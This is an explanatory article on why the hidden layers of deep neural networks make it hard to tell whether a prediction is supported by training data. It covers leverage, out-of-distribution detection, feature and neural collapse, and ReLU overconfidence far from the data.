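# Why hidden layers make it hard to tell whether a neural network's prediction rests on its training data

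## What hidden layers do, and what it means for a prediction to rest on data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on training examples until the function's outputs come close to the right answers. A deep neural network computes its output in stages, and the stages between the input and the output are its hidden layers. Such networks label photographs, transcribe speech and write text, and many give a probability with each answer. Neither the answer nor the probability shows whether the training examples contained anything relevant to the input. A network trained on chest X-rays will return a diagnosis and a percentage in the same format for a chest X-ray, a photograph of a knee or random noise. Researchers disagree about why it is so hard to tell whether the training examples bear on an input, and much of the disagreement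 is about what the hidden layers do.

### From input to answer

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, starts with a network that classifies a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels as "dog" or "cat". The input is 30,000 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A popular one, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The results from all the units form a new list of numbers, the hidden representation of the picture (researchers also call these numbers features or activations). The next layer does the same with this list, using its own weights. Hanada calls a network deep if it has at least two hidden layers, though others reserve the word for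 networks with many more.

Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Hanada's smallest example is a network for "exclusive or", which should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No single unit can do this, but two hidden units and an output unit can. One hidden unit outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, the other outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the output unit gives 1 when both hidden units do. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden representation, (1, 1). The answer doesn't depend on which of the two the network received, and no calculation after the hidden layer can recover which it was.

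Nobody chooses what the units in a large network compute. Hanada notes that the useful features in a classifier of animal pictures range from edges, through fur textures and ear shapes, to something like "striped pattern". Valentin (2022) contrasts such networks with traditional models, whose intermediate values have a definite structure, in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*. A network often has millions of intermediate values, but no one can look up the one that stands for "resembles the training data", because nobody built one in.

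The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ into probabilities:

*y*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / (exp(*a*₁) + … + exp(*a*ₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 66.5%, is its confidence. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same result. Hanada mentions this as a programming convenience, but it also means that the output loses any information in the overall level of the scores. And because the probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed classes, the network can't answer "none of these" unless someone adds it as a class.

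Training sets the weights. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples, and the computer repeatedly nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the cost. Developers then measure performance on a test set that they kept out of training. The test pictures usually come from the same collection, so a good score says little about other kinds of picture. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and an answer requires only the weights and the new input. The network does not consult the training examples when it answers. Their owner could delete them and every answer would stay the same. (A nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, compares each new input with stored examples, so the distance to the closest one is available for free.)

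### Three meanings of "grounded in data"

People who call a prediction grounded in data may mean that it has support, in that the training data include examples that constrain the answer for similar inputs. They may mean that the answer depends on the particular input, so that a picture that differed in relevant ways would have produced a different answer. Or they may just mean that the answer is true.

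A prediction can easily have one of these properties without the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained only on trucks and cars. Given a dog, it may confidently answer "truck" if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match some features of the dog. That answer depends on the input, but no training example supports it and it is false. Now suppose that nearly every boxy vehicle in the training set was a truck, and the input is a boxy car. The answer "truck" then has support in the training data and depends on the input, but it is still false. If a truck stands in front of a camera with its lens cap on, and the model happens to output "truck" for the black image, the answer is true by luck.

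### A model in which support has a number

In some models anyone can read support off a formula. Take five measurements at *x* = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and fit a straight line to them by least squares. If each measurement carries independent noise of variance σ², the height of the fitted line at a new point *x* has variance σ²*h*(*x*), where *h* is the leverage of that point:

*h*(*x*) = 1/5 + *x*²/10

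The 1/5 comes from uncertainty in the line's average height, which is estimated from five measurements. The *x*²/10 comes from uncertainty in its slope, since distance from the centre multiplies any error in the slope. Leverage is 0.2 at *x* = 0, 0.6 at *x* = 2 and 10.2 at *x* = 10, so the fitted value has 51 times as much variance at 10 as at 0. The formula uses the positions of the measurements but not the measured values. Leverage also falls where data is added, as a measure of support should. One extra measurement at *x* = 10 would cut the leverage there from 10.2 to about 0.91.

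*On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) builds on an old rule under which a prediction counts as extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the highest leverage among the training points. For the five measurements, that cutoff is 0.6, so any prediction at an input below −2 or above 2 is extrapolation.

Leverage works fairly well as a warning of large errors. Endo (2022), in *Applicability Domain of Polyparameter Linear Free Energy Relationship Models*, tested it on linear models that predict how a chemical divides between, for example, octanol and water. Endo counted a prediction as an extrapolation if its leverage was over three times the training average, and an error as large if it exceeded three times the scatter of the training fit. With 20 training compounds, 17% of the extrapolations and 3.3% of the other predictions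 had large errors. With 100 compounds, the figures fell to 4.7% and 0.94%. Large errors were therefore more common where the training data gave less support, but most extrapolations were still acceptably accurate.

All of this assumes that a straight line is the right model. If the true relation bends somewhere past *x* = 2, the line can miss badly at 10, and its leverage gives no hint of it. Merely allowing for a bend changes the picture. Adding an *x*² term to the model adds (*x*² − 2)²/14 to the leverage, with the same five measurements:

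| New point | Leverage, straight line | Leverage, curve with an *x*² term |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| *x* = 2 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| *x* = 10 | 10.2 | 696.2 |

Conn and colleagues found that with a curve of this type, even a prediction in the middle of the data can count as extrapolation if it falls in a wide gap. How well five measurements support a prediction at *x* = 10 depends on what we assume about the relation.

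### Noise and lack of data

Leverage, *h*(*x*), accounts for only part of the prediction error. A new measurement will differ from the fitted line partly because measurements are noisy and partly because the line is uncertain, and the variance of the difference is σ²(1 + *h*(*x*)). The classical prediction interval, which Fadnavis (2026) recovers as a special case in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, has a width proportional to the square root of this variance. The 1 represents noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove. The *h*(*x*) represents epistemic uncertainty, which *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces to a lack of data sufficiently similar to the input, and which adding such data reduces.

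A confidence score doesn't show how much data supports a prediction. Hanada considers a coin that came up heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The best single estimate for the chance of heads is 0.85, but values from about 0.7 to 0.95 are also plausible. After 1,700 heads in 2,000 tosses, the best estimate would be the same, but the plausible range would be much narrower. A classifier's confidence score is like the 0.85 without the range. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) points out that people often misread these output probabilities as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

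### Why a deep network has no such number ready

In theory, leverage has an analogue for neural networks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) approximates the epistemic variance of a prediction as *g*ᵀΣ*g*. The vector *g* lists how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly, and Σ, the covariance matrix of the weights, describes how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. For the straight line, the only weights are the height at zero and the slope, so *g* is (1, *x*). Σ is diagonal with entries σ²/5 and σ²/10, and the formula gives exactly σ²(1/5 + *x*²/10).

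The main difficulty is Σ, which has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights, small by current standards, needs a trillion entries, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* calls the direct calculation "prohibitively expensive". The formula also treats the prediction as a nearly linear function of the weights around their trained values. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) argues that neural networks are too non-convex for this, and that the classical argument behind the formula does not hold. Ordinary training does not produce Σ either. It keeps a single setting of the weights and, as Grünefeld and colleagues put it, discards the information that an uncertainty estimate needs. Rebuilding that information requires the training data, which is typically unavailable for large language models.

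Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, describe an approximation that takes only as much compute as one gradient computation, and report competitive results on a weather simulator that contains a neural network. Grünefeld and colleagues simplify further by replacing Σ with the identity matrix, which leaves only the squared length of *g*. They argue that a Σ from stand-in data distorts the estimate in favour of whatever that data covers. On small synthetic problems, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with much slower reference calculations.

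That is a respectable result, but the straight line shows what the shortcut can leave out. The squared length of (1, *x*) is 1 + *x*², which is smallest at *x* = 0 wherever the measurements were. If all five were moved near *x* = 100, the estimate would still be lowest at 0. In a network, *g* depends on the trained weights, so the data still affect it somewhat, but the term that recorded where the data lay is gone. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) still lists epistemic uncertainty in deep networks among the most critical open challenges in machine learning.

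### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Without a leverage formula, most researchers have turned to the cruder question of whether an input resembles the training data at all. The training examples came from a process, usually unknown, called the training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the common "closed-set assumption" that later inputs will come from that same process. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one.

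The familiar domain is the range of inputs on which the training data give reason to expect a model to be reliable. It need not match the training distribution. For example, scans of a very rare disease can belong to the distribution that a hospital's scans are drawn from, even if the training set contains none. A scan from another hospital may be out of distribution and still have plenty of support in the training data.

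In a semantic shift, the inputs include new kinds of thing, such as an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, and the model has no correct label to give. In a covariate shift, familiar things appear under new conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Researchers disagree on whether the night images are out-of-distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues count both kinds of shift as OOD, while *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier ought to handle them. Calling the night images in-distribution does little to settle whether the training data support a prediction, since daytime images only partly constrain the answer for a night scene. Valentin raises a case that is harder to classify, in which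 the training data contain the feature pairs (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) but never (B, B). It is unclear whether (B, B) should count as OOD, even if the model does well on it.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is, using the model's output, its hidden representations or the input itself, and flags inputs whose score passes a threshold. The simplest detector gives higher scores to inputs on which the model is less confident. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose two unfamiliar images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUROC applies only to the familiar and unfamiliar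 inputs used in the test, and it doesn't provide a threshold for practical use.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a network's hidden representations. The researcher leaves the network's weights unchanged, collects representations for inputs with and without the property, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Li and colleagues use this method to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden representation, though the network's later layers may not use it. The probe also learned from labelled examples of unfamiliar images, which a system in ordinary use doesn't have.

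Researchers have used these tools to argue for four different accounts of why support is so hard to read off a deep network:

- The hidden layers discard the evidence, because training rewards them only for what helps with the training task, and an unfamiliar input can end up with the same hidden representation as a familiar one (feature collapse).
- The evidence survives in the hidden representations, and the usual output simply makes no use of it.
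- The familiar domain has no fixed boundary, so there is no single fact about an input's familiarity for the network to report.
- Support is a relation between a prediction and the training data, and people can check it only from outside the network.

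## The view that hidden layers discard the evidence

If every picture in the training set is a chest X-ray, knowing that a picture is an X-ray never helps a network choose between "pneumonia" and "healthy", so the network can ignore this information without penalty. But the same information would show that a photograph of a knee is unlike the training data.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a hidden layer can remove such evidence. It takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and has two hidden units:

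*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*₁)

The score for class A is *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the score for class B is its negative. Suppose that in the training data *x*₁ runs from 0 to 3 for class A and from −3 to 0 for class B, while *x*₂ stays between −1 and 1 for both. The input (2, 0.3) has the hidden representation (2, 0), which gives scores of 2 and −2 and a confidence of 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁴), or 98.2%, in class A. The input (2, 500) is unlike anything in the training data, but it has the same hidden representation and so the same confidence. Both hidden units give *x*₂ a weight of zero, so anything computed from *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the same for both inputs.

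### Information about the source can only fall

Let *D* record where an input came from, either the training distribution or some other process. The source determines what kind of input *X* arrives, the first layer computes *Z*₁ from *X*, and the second computes *Z*₂ from *Z*₁:

*D* → *X* → *Z*₁ → *Z*₂

Mutual information, written *I*(*D*; *Z*), is the number of bits by which seeing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *D*. For any chain of this form, the data-processing inequality holds:

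*I*(*D*; *X*) ≥ *I*(*D*; *Z*₁) ≥ *I*(*D*; *Z*₂)

The reason is simple. Anyone who has *Z*₁ can compute *Z*₂ from it, so whatever a detector can work out from layer 2, a detector at layer 1 can work out too. (In networks with shortcuts around a layer, *Z*₁ has to include everything that the shortcuts carry forward.)

Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the small network are equally common and differ only in *x*₂, which is near 0 for familiar inputs and near 500 for unfamiliar ones. The input then carries one bit of information about whether it is familiar, but the hidden layer carries none. Losing only part of this information also causes errors. By Fano's inequality, if a layer retains 0.1 bits about which of two equally common sources an input came from, any detector that reads the layer will misjudge at least 32% of inputs.

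In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) apply the same reasoning to entropy, the total amount of variation in a representation, which also cannot increase from one layer to the next. They expect detectors that use deeper layers to be less conservative, flagging fewer new inputs as unfamiliar.

The data-processing inequality still allows a layer to keep all the information it receives, however. Adding the units ReLU(*x*₂) and ReLU(−*x*₂) to the small network would preserve everything, since subtracting the second from the first gives *x*₂. The inequality therefore shows only that later layers cannot recover evidence that has been lost. Supporting the view also requires a reason to think that training causes such a loss.

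### Why training might remove it

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a proof. They split the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show what general kind of picture it is, and assume that the two are statistically independent. All the training pictures come from one domain, such as satellite images. The proof concerns a representation *z* that keeps everything needed to predict the label *y* and minimizes

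*I*(*x*; *z*) − β*I*(*z*; *y*)

The first term penalizes each bit that *z* retains about the input, the second rewards bits about the label, and β sets their relative weight. A bit about the domain adds to the penalty but not the reward, so the best *z* contains no information about domain features. Their example is a classifier that labels Barney, the purple cartoon character, a dinosaur because colour never mattered in training.

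This follows almost directly from the objective, which already includes a penalty on information. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, has no such penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not compress fully, and that their experiments did not directly measure zero information. A detector can also perform badly because it uses the remaining information poorly.

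Ordinary training can leave evidence in the hidden layers even when keeping it does not reduce the training error. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the error signal at its unit multiplied by the input value that the weight applies to. If *x*₂ were exactly 0 in every training example, the gradient for its weights would always be 0, and training would leave those weights at their random starting values. An input with *x*₂ = 500 would then change the hidden representation enormously.

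The pressure to remove this evidence usually comes from weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, a weight that nothing else changes halves about every 14,000 steps. A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), relies on both halves of this argument, that cross-entropy gives little incentive to preserve domain features and that weight decay or gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions discourages spending capacity on them. Developers also randomly crop and recolour training pictures to improve accuracy, which adds to the effect by training the network to ignore style. How much evidence disappears should therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the data.

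### Feature collapse beneath a distance-aware output

Replacing the softmax output with something that measures distance from the training data, such as a Gaussian process, might fix the problem. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new point with the training points, and the variance of its prediction grows as the new point moves away from them. Suppose there is one noise-free training point, and the similarity between two points at distance *d* is *k* = exp(−*d*²/2). The variance at a new point is then 1 − *k*², which is 0 at the training point and close to 1 a few units away.

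Distances between raw pixel values are a poor guide to what pictures show, so deep kernel learning feeds the Gaussian process a network's hidden representations instead. If the training point is (2, 0.3) and the new point is (2, 500), the distance between the raw inputs is 499.7 and the variance is 1, the maximum. With the small network's hidden representations, the distance and the variance are both 0. The Gaussian process measures distance correctly, but the hidden layer has already mapped both inputs to the same point. This is called feature collapse, and Postels and colleagues describe it as a side effect of ignoring features irrelevant to the task, which is part of what makes classifiers good.

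Deep kernel learning can make the collapse worse, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain. The method trains the layers and the Gaussian process together, using an objective with one term for fitting the data and another that penalizes complexity. Near the end of training, the first term settles at a constant, which leaves the penalty:

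log |*K* + σ²*I*|

Here *K* is the table of similarities between training points, σ² is the noise variance, *I* is the identity matrix, and the bars denote the determinant. For two training points with similarity *k*, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − *k*². If σ² is 0.01 and the points are far apart, so that *k* is 0, the penalty is about 0.02. If the layers move the points together until *k* is 0.99, the penalty drops to −3.2. The objective therefore favors layers that move the training points closer together, as long as the predictions still fit.

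The penalty involves only training points, so the squeezing of unfamiliar inputs is a by-product. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with two clusters of points on a plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. A network with no constraint on its layers flattened the whole plane onto a single line, which put a marked point from an empty area on top of one of the classes. The effect on photographs varied between two deep kernel models with unconstrained layers, both about 94% accurate on the photographs they were trained to classify. At detecting pictures of house numbers, one had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, and the other had 0.876.

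### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers show a related pattern late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, covering three network designs and seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. They tracked the last hidden layer and found four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

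- The representations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them, as far apart as possible.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's choice becomes simply the class with the nearest mean.

For *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(*C* − 1). The means of three classes form a triangle, 120° apart as seen from its centre, and those of ten classes are about 96° apart in nine dimensions. ResNet-50, a common network, has 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer. If it collapsed completely on ten classes, the training images would not differ at all in 2,039 directions. The nearest-mean rule is also a bad sign, because it picks a class however far the input is from every mean.

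Developers have little reason to stop this process, since the networks kept improving during it. Their test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points after they stopped making mistakes on their training data.

In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues treat neural collapse as the extreme case of the loss they describe. They trained classifiers on eight narrow datasets, and on six of them the representations varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. Photographs of rocks, which look very different even within a class, were an exception, with representations that varied in about 62 times as many directions as there were classes. Narrow training also caused collapse in a network that started with rich features from a broad collection of images, which suggests that the cause is the training objective rather than a poor starting point. Some evidence survived even on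 the six collapsed datasets, where unfamiliar images usually had a larger component outside the class directions than familiar ones. Yang and colleagues do not claim that no scoring rule could recover the signal.

A stronger objection is that neural collapse describes the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. This ratio collapsed on the training images but not on the test images, even though both came from the same collection. They also explain that new images can't in practice collapse completely onto the correct points, because that would mean ten training examples were enough to learn the best possible classifier. If new images from the same collection don't fall exactly on the class means, there is no reason to assume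 that unfamiliar images do. Neural collapse makes feature collapse more plausible, but an unfamiliar input could still have a distinctive representation.

### What depth adds

This can also happen without hidden layers. In the small example, *h*₁ − *h*₂ always equals *x*₁, so the scores are *x*₁ and −*x*₁, and a linear classifier with no hidden layer would give (2, 0.3) and (2, 500) the same 98.2%. More generally, any linear map with fewer outputs than inputs gives many inputs the same output. If a linear classifier reduces 30,000 pixel values to two scores, a picture can change in at least 29,998 independent directions without affecting either score.

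The information lost in a single linear layer is easy to describe. If a change *v* has no effect on the output for one input, it has none for any input, and standard linear algebra can find all such changes. But a ReLU unit blocks changes only while its total input is negative, so the changes that a deep ReLU network ignores differ from one input to another. Each layer can discard more evidence, and by the data-processing inequality, no later layer can restore it. Hui and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a form of neural collapse also occurs in earlier layers, which they call "cascading collapse".

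Stacking layers can spoil a design that handles unfamiliar inputs well. A radial basis function (RBF) network with one layer stores a set of centres and responds to an input according to its distance from each. Far from every centre, all the responses are close to zero, so the network has no strong evidence for any class. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* that this safeguard fails when several such layers are trained together. Training placed centres near every class except one. Examples of the remaining class produced a vector of zeros in the early layers, and training placed a centre at zero in the last layer to recognize them. Inputs far from all the training data also produced zeros, so the network confidently assigned them to that class.

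Khanna and colleagues fixed this by passing forward a second number that stays near zero once an input has been far from every centre in some layer. At first the fix didn't work because training gave each layer at least one centre so broad that almost no input counted as far from it, so they also had to penalize broad centres.

The original input is still available, and by the same inequality it contains at least as much information about its source as any layer does. So the loss of evidence in hidden layers explains why the last layer or the output may be unable to show that an input is unfamiliar, but it does not rule out a separate check on the input.

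### Confidence far from the data

A network can also give a more confident prediction for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one. In the small network, moving *x*₁ from 2 to 20 raises the confidence from 98.2% to almost exactly 100%, although no training example had an *x*₁ above 3. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, normally behave this way.

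Their theorem covers networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLU, a variant called leaky ReLU, and max pooling, which takes the largest of a group of values. Such a network divides the space of all inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within region *r* its class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

*f*(*x*) = *V*ʳ*x* + *a*ʳ

The condition is that no *V*ʳ contains two identical rows, meaning that no two classes respond to changes in the input in exactly the same way within any region. When this holds, almost every input *x* has a class whose confidence at α*x* approaches 1 as the multiplier α grows without limit.

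Multiplying the input *x* by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so it must eventually stay in one. From then on, the score of class *k* is α(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is that class's row of *V*ʳ, so the score changes linearly with α at slope *v*ₖ·*x*. Because the rows differ, one class has the largest slope for almost every *x*. Its lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax confidence approaches 1.

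The small network has two regions, one for positive and one for negative *x*₁, and the rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in both. The exceptions allowed by "almost every" are inputs with *x*₁ = 0, such as (0, 500), where the scores are tied and confidence stays at 50% at every scale. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a popular correction for overconfidence, only makes confidence rise more slowly as the input is scaled up. If the constant is 10, confidence is back to 98.2% at *x*₁ = 20 and almost 100% at *x*₁ = 200.

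Not all classifiers are overconfident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a one-layer RBF network's confidence approaches an even split between the classes as the input moves away from that data. Their bound depends on how quickly each centre's response fades with distance and how strongly the centres favour particular classes. For two classes, with a fading rate of 1 and a strength of 10, confidence must lie between 49% and 51% once the nearest training point is 2.5 units away.

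The researchers who proved the theorem point out that it has an important limit. Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, so nobody can keep multiplying them forever. To test how far the problem reaches, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the results back to the valid range. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks given extra training called ACET. In ACET, half of every training batch consists of noise images. The procedure searches near each noise image for the one that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to give every class equal confidence there.

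| Training images | Median multiplier, ordinary | Median multiplier, ACET | Over 95% confident after clipping, ordinary | Over 95% confident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

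Ordinary networks still gave nearly all the clipped images high confidence, so the problem also occurs with valid images. These images are odd, however, because at the median multiplier for CIFAR-10, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum and leaves a mostly white picture. On smoothed noise without any multiplication, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5%, which is far too high for noise but lower than its 94.9% average on CIFAR-10 test images.

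ACET helped a great deal with noise and hardly changed accuracy, but it did not help with unfamiliar photographs that resemble the familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 76.4% with both ordinary training and ACET. The theorem also still applies, because a network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, and multiplying an input by a large enough number will almost always make it confident.

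Changing a network's design can guarantee a limit on its confidence. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size, keeps a network's scores bounded, so its confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100% on inputs far from the training data. Many current language models use normalization of this kind. The guarantee is weak, though, because bounded scores can still produce a confidence of 98.2% on an unfamiliar input.

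For other networks, Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score is a weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden representation, with positive weights, plus a constant. The ordinary scores grow in proportion to the hidden representation, so the squares eventually outgrow them. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class can then approach 100% confidence as an input grows without limit. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to the one in the earlier theorem, they also prove that the extra class eventually gets the highest score for almost every input. The proofs don't establish how far from the training data an input must be before this happens. For inputs closer to the training data, the method depends on extra training with a collection of unfamiliar images.

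In the small network, the extra class could have the score 0.1(*h*₁² + *h*₂²) − 4. At the input (2, 0.3) this score is −3.6, and the network is still 97.8% confident in class A. The extra class becomes the most probable when *x*₁ passes about 13, and at *x*₁ = 20 it gets nearly all the probability, because the hidden representation there is (20, 0), well outside the range seen in training. The hidden layer kept this evidence, but the original output turned it into extra confidence. The input (2, 500) still has the hidden representation (2, 0), so even with the extra class the network is 97.8% confident in class A there.

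## The view that the evidence survives inside the network

Feature collapse is usually incomplete in trained image classifiers, so some researchers argue that the evidence is still inside the network but missing from the output. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes an early attempt to use this evidence. Rejecting images with a low softmax probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", meaningless pictures that networks label with high confidence. The paper proposes an extension, OpenMax, that uses the network's activations to decide whether to reject an image as unknown.

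### The absence of familiar features

In a table of flower measurements, a new species of iris can stand out because its petals are much shorter than those of the known species. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, note that this kind of outlier detection has worked poorly on the hidden representations of deep networks. Detection works better with a cruder rule that flags an image as unfamiliar if its highest class score, before softmax, is low. They propose that the rule works mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them.

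Suppose the score for "dog" is the sum of the last hidden layer's activations for fur, ears and snout, and a typical dog gives each a value of 2. A teapot might give 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its score is then 0.6, compared with 6 for the dog, which marks the teapot as unfamiliar even though no feature responds to spouts or handles.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. On average, an image from the six familiar classes produced activations above 1 in about 10 features, compared with about 6 for an image from the other four. Earlier studies had found that the hidden representations of unfamiliar images are also shorter, with length measured as the square root of the sum of the squared activations.

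The difference could have come from the backgrounds, so they ran another test on photographs for which outlines of the main objects were available. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, then blurred the object in each picture but not the background. If a feature's activation changed, the feature had to depend at least partly on the object. They then took pictures of seven unfamiliar kinds of object, such as cats and cars, and worked out which features accounted for the low scores. In the picture with the lowest top score, 6.2 points of the shortfall came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise its class score. Another 1.1 points came from features that a familiar object normally suppresses and that lower its class score when active. All the other object-related features added less than 0.2. Across all 857 unfamiliar pictures,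 nearly all the variation in scores came from features that normally respond to a familiar object.

The hypothesis also predicts that a network will mistake a familiar object for an unfamiliar one when the object is hard to see, because its features are missing too. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects but not the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC for telling them apart fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Training on more classes should help, because it produces more features that an unfamiliar image can fail to activate. In a test with ten familiar and ten unfamiliar classes, adding 80 other classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that narrow training makes representations collapse.

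### What familiar features cannot show

If unfamiliarity shows up only as the absence of familiar features, a familiar object can hide an unfamiliar one. In a photograph of a dog next to a machine that resembles nothing in the training data, the dog activates the usual dog features, the top score is high, and the detector doesn't flag the image. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, but this helps only if the object locator finds the machine.

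*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) describes a harder case, in which an image is unusual because of something the network never learned to represent, such as a small flaw in an otherwise normal product. The method identifies which part of the input accounts for the network's representation, compares it with the whole input, and treats a mismatch as a sign of novelty. Adding this mismatch score to an ordinary familiarity score cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. The new score must use the input or an earlier layer, which suggests that some of the evidence had not survived in the final representation.

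Networks also tend to confuse, with high confidence, new categories and the training classes they closely resemble. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this tendency the "familiarity trap."

Dietterich and Guyer think this limitation comes from learning features on data that lacks the new classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which researchers raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens later ignored a rod held in the direction they had never seen.

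### Drift towards a constant answer

Weak activations also affect the network's output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become less like the training data, the output often moves towards the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier, that prediction matches the mix of labels in the training data. If 50% of the training examples were cats, 30% dogs and 20% rabbits, it would be a 50% chance of cat, 30% of dog and 20% of rabbit.

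Their explanation starts with a single layer, whose weights *W*, constants *b* and nonlinear function σ turn the incoming representation φ into:

σ(*W*φ + *b*)

After training, familiar representations lie mostly in a few directions, and *W* responds most strongly to those same directions. More of an unfamiliar representation lies in other directions, so *W*φ is smaller. The next layer therefore receives a weaker signal, and the signal weakens further through the later layers. The constants don't depend on the input, so their share of the result grows. In the trained networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the constants alone produced an output close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

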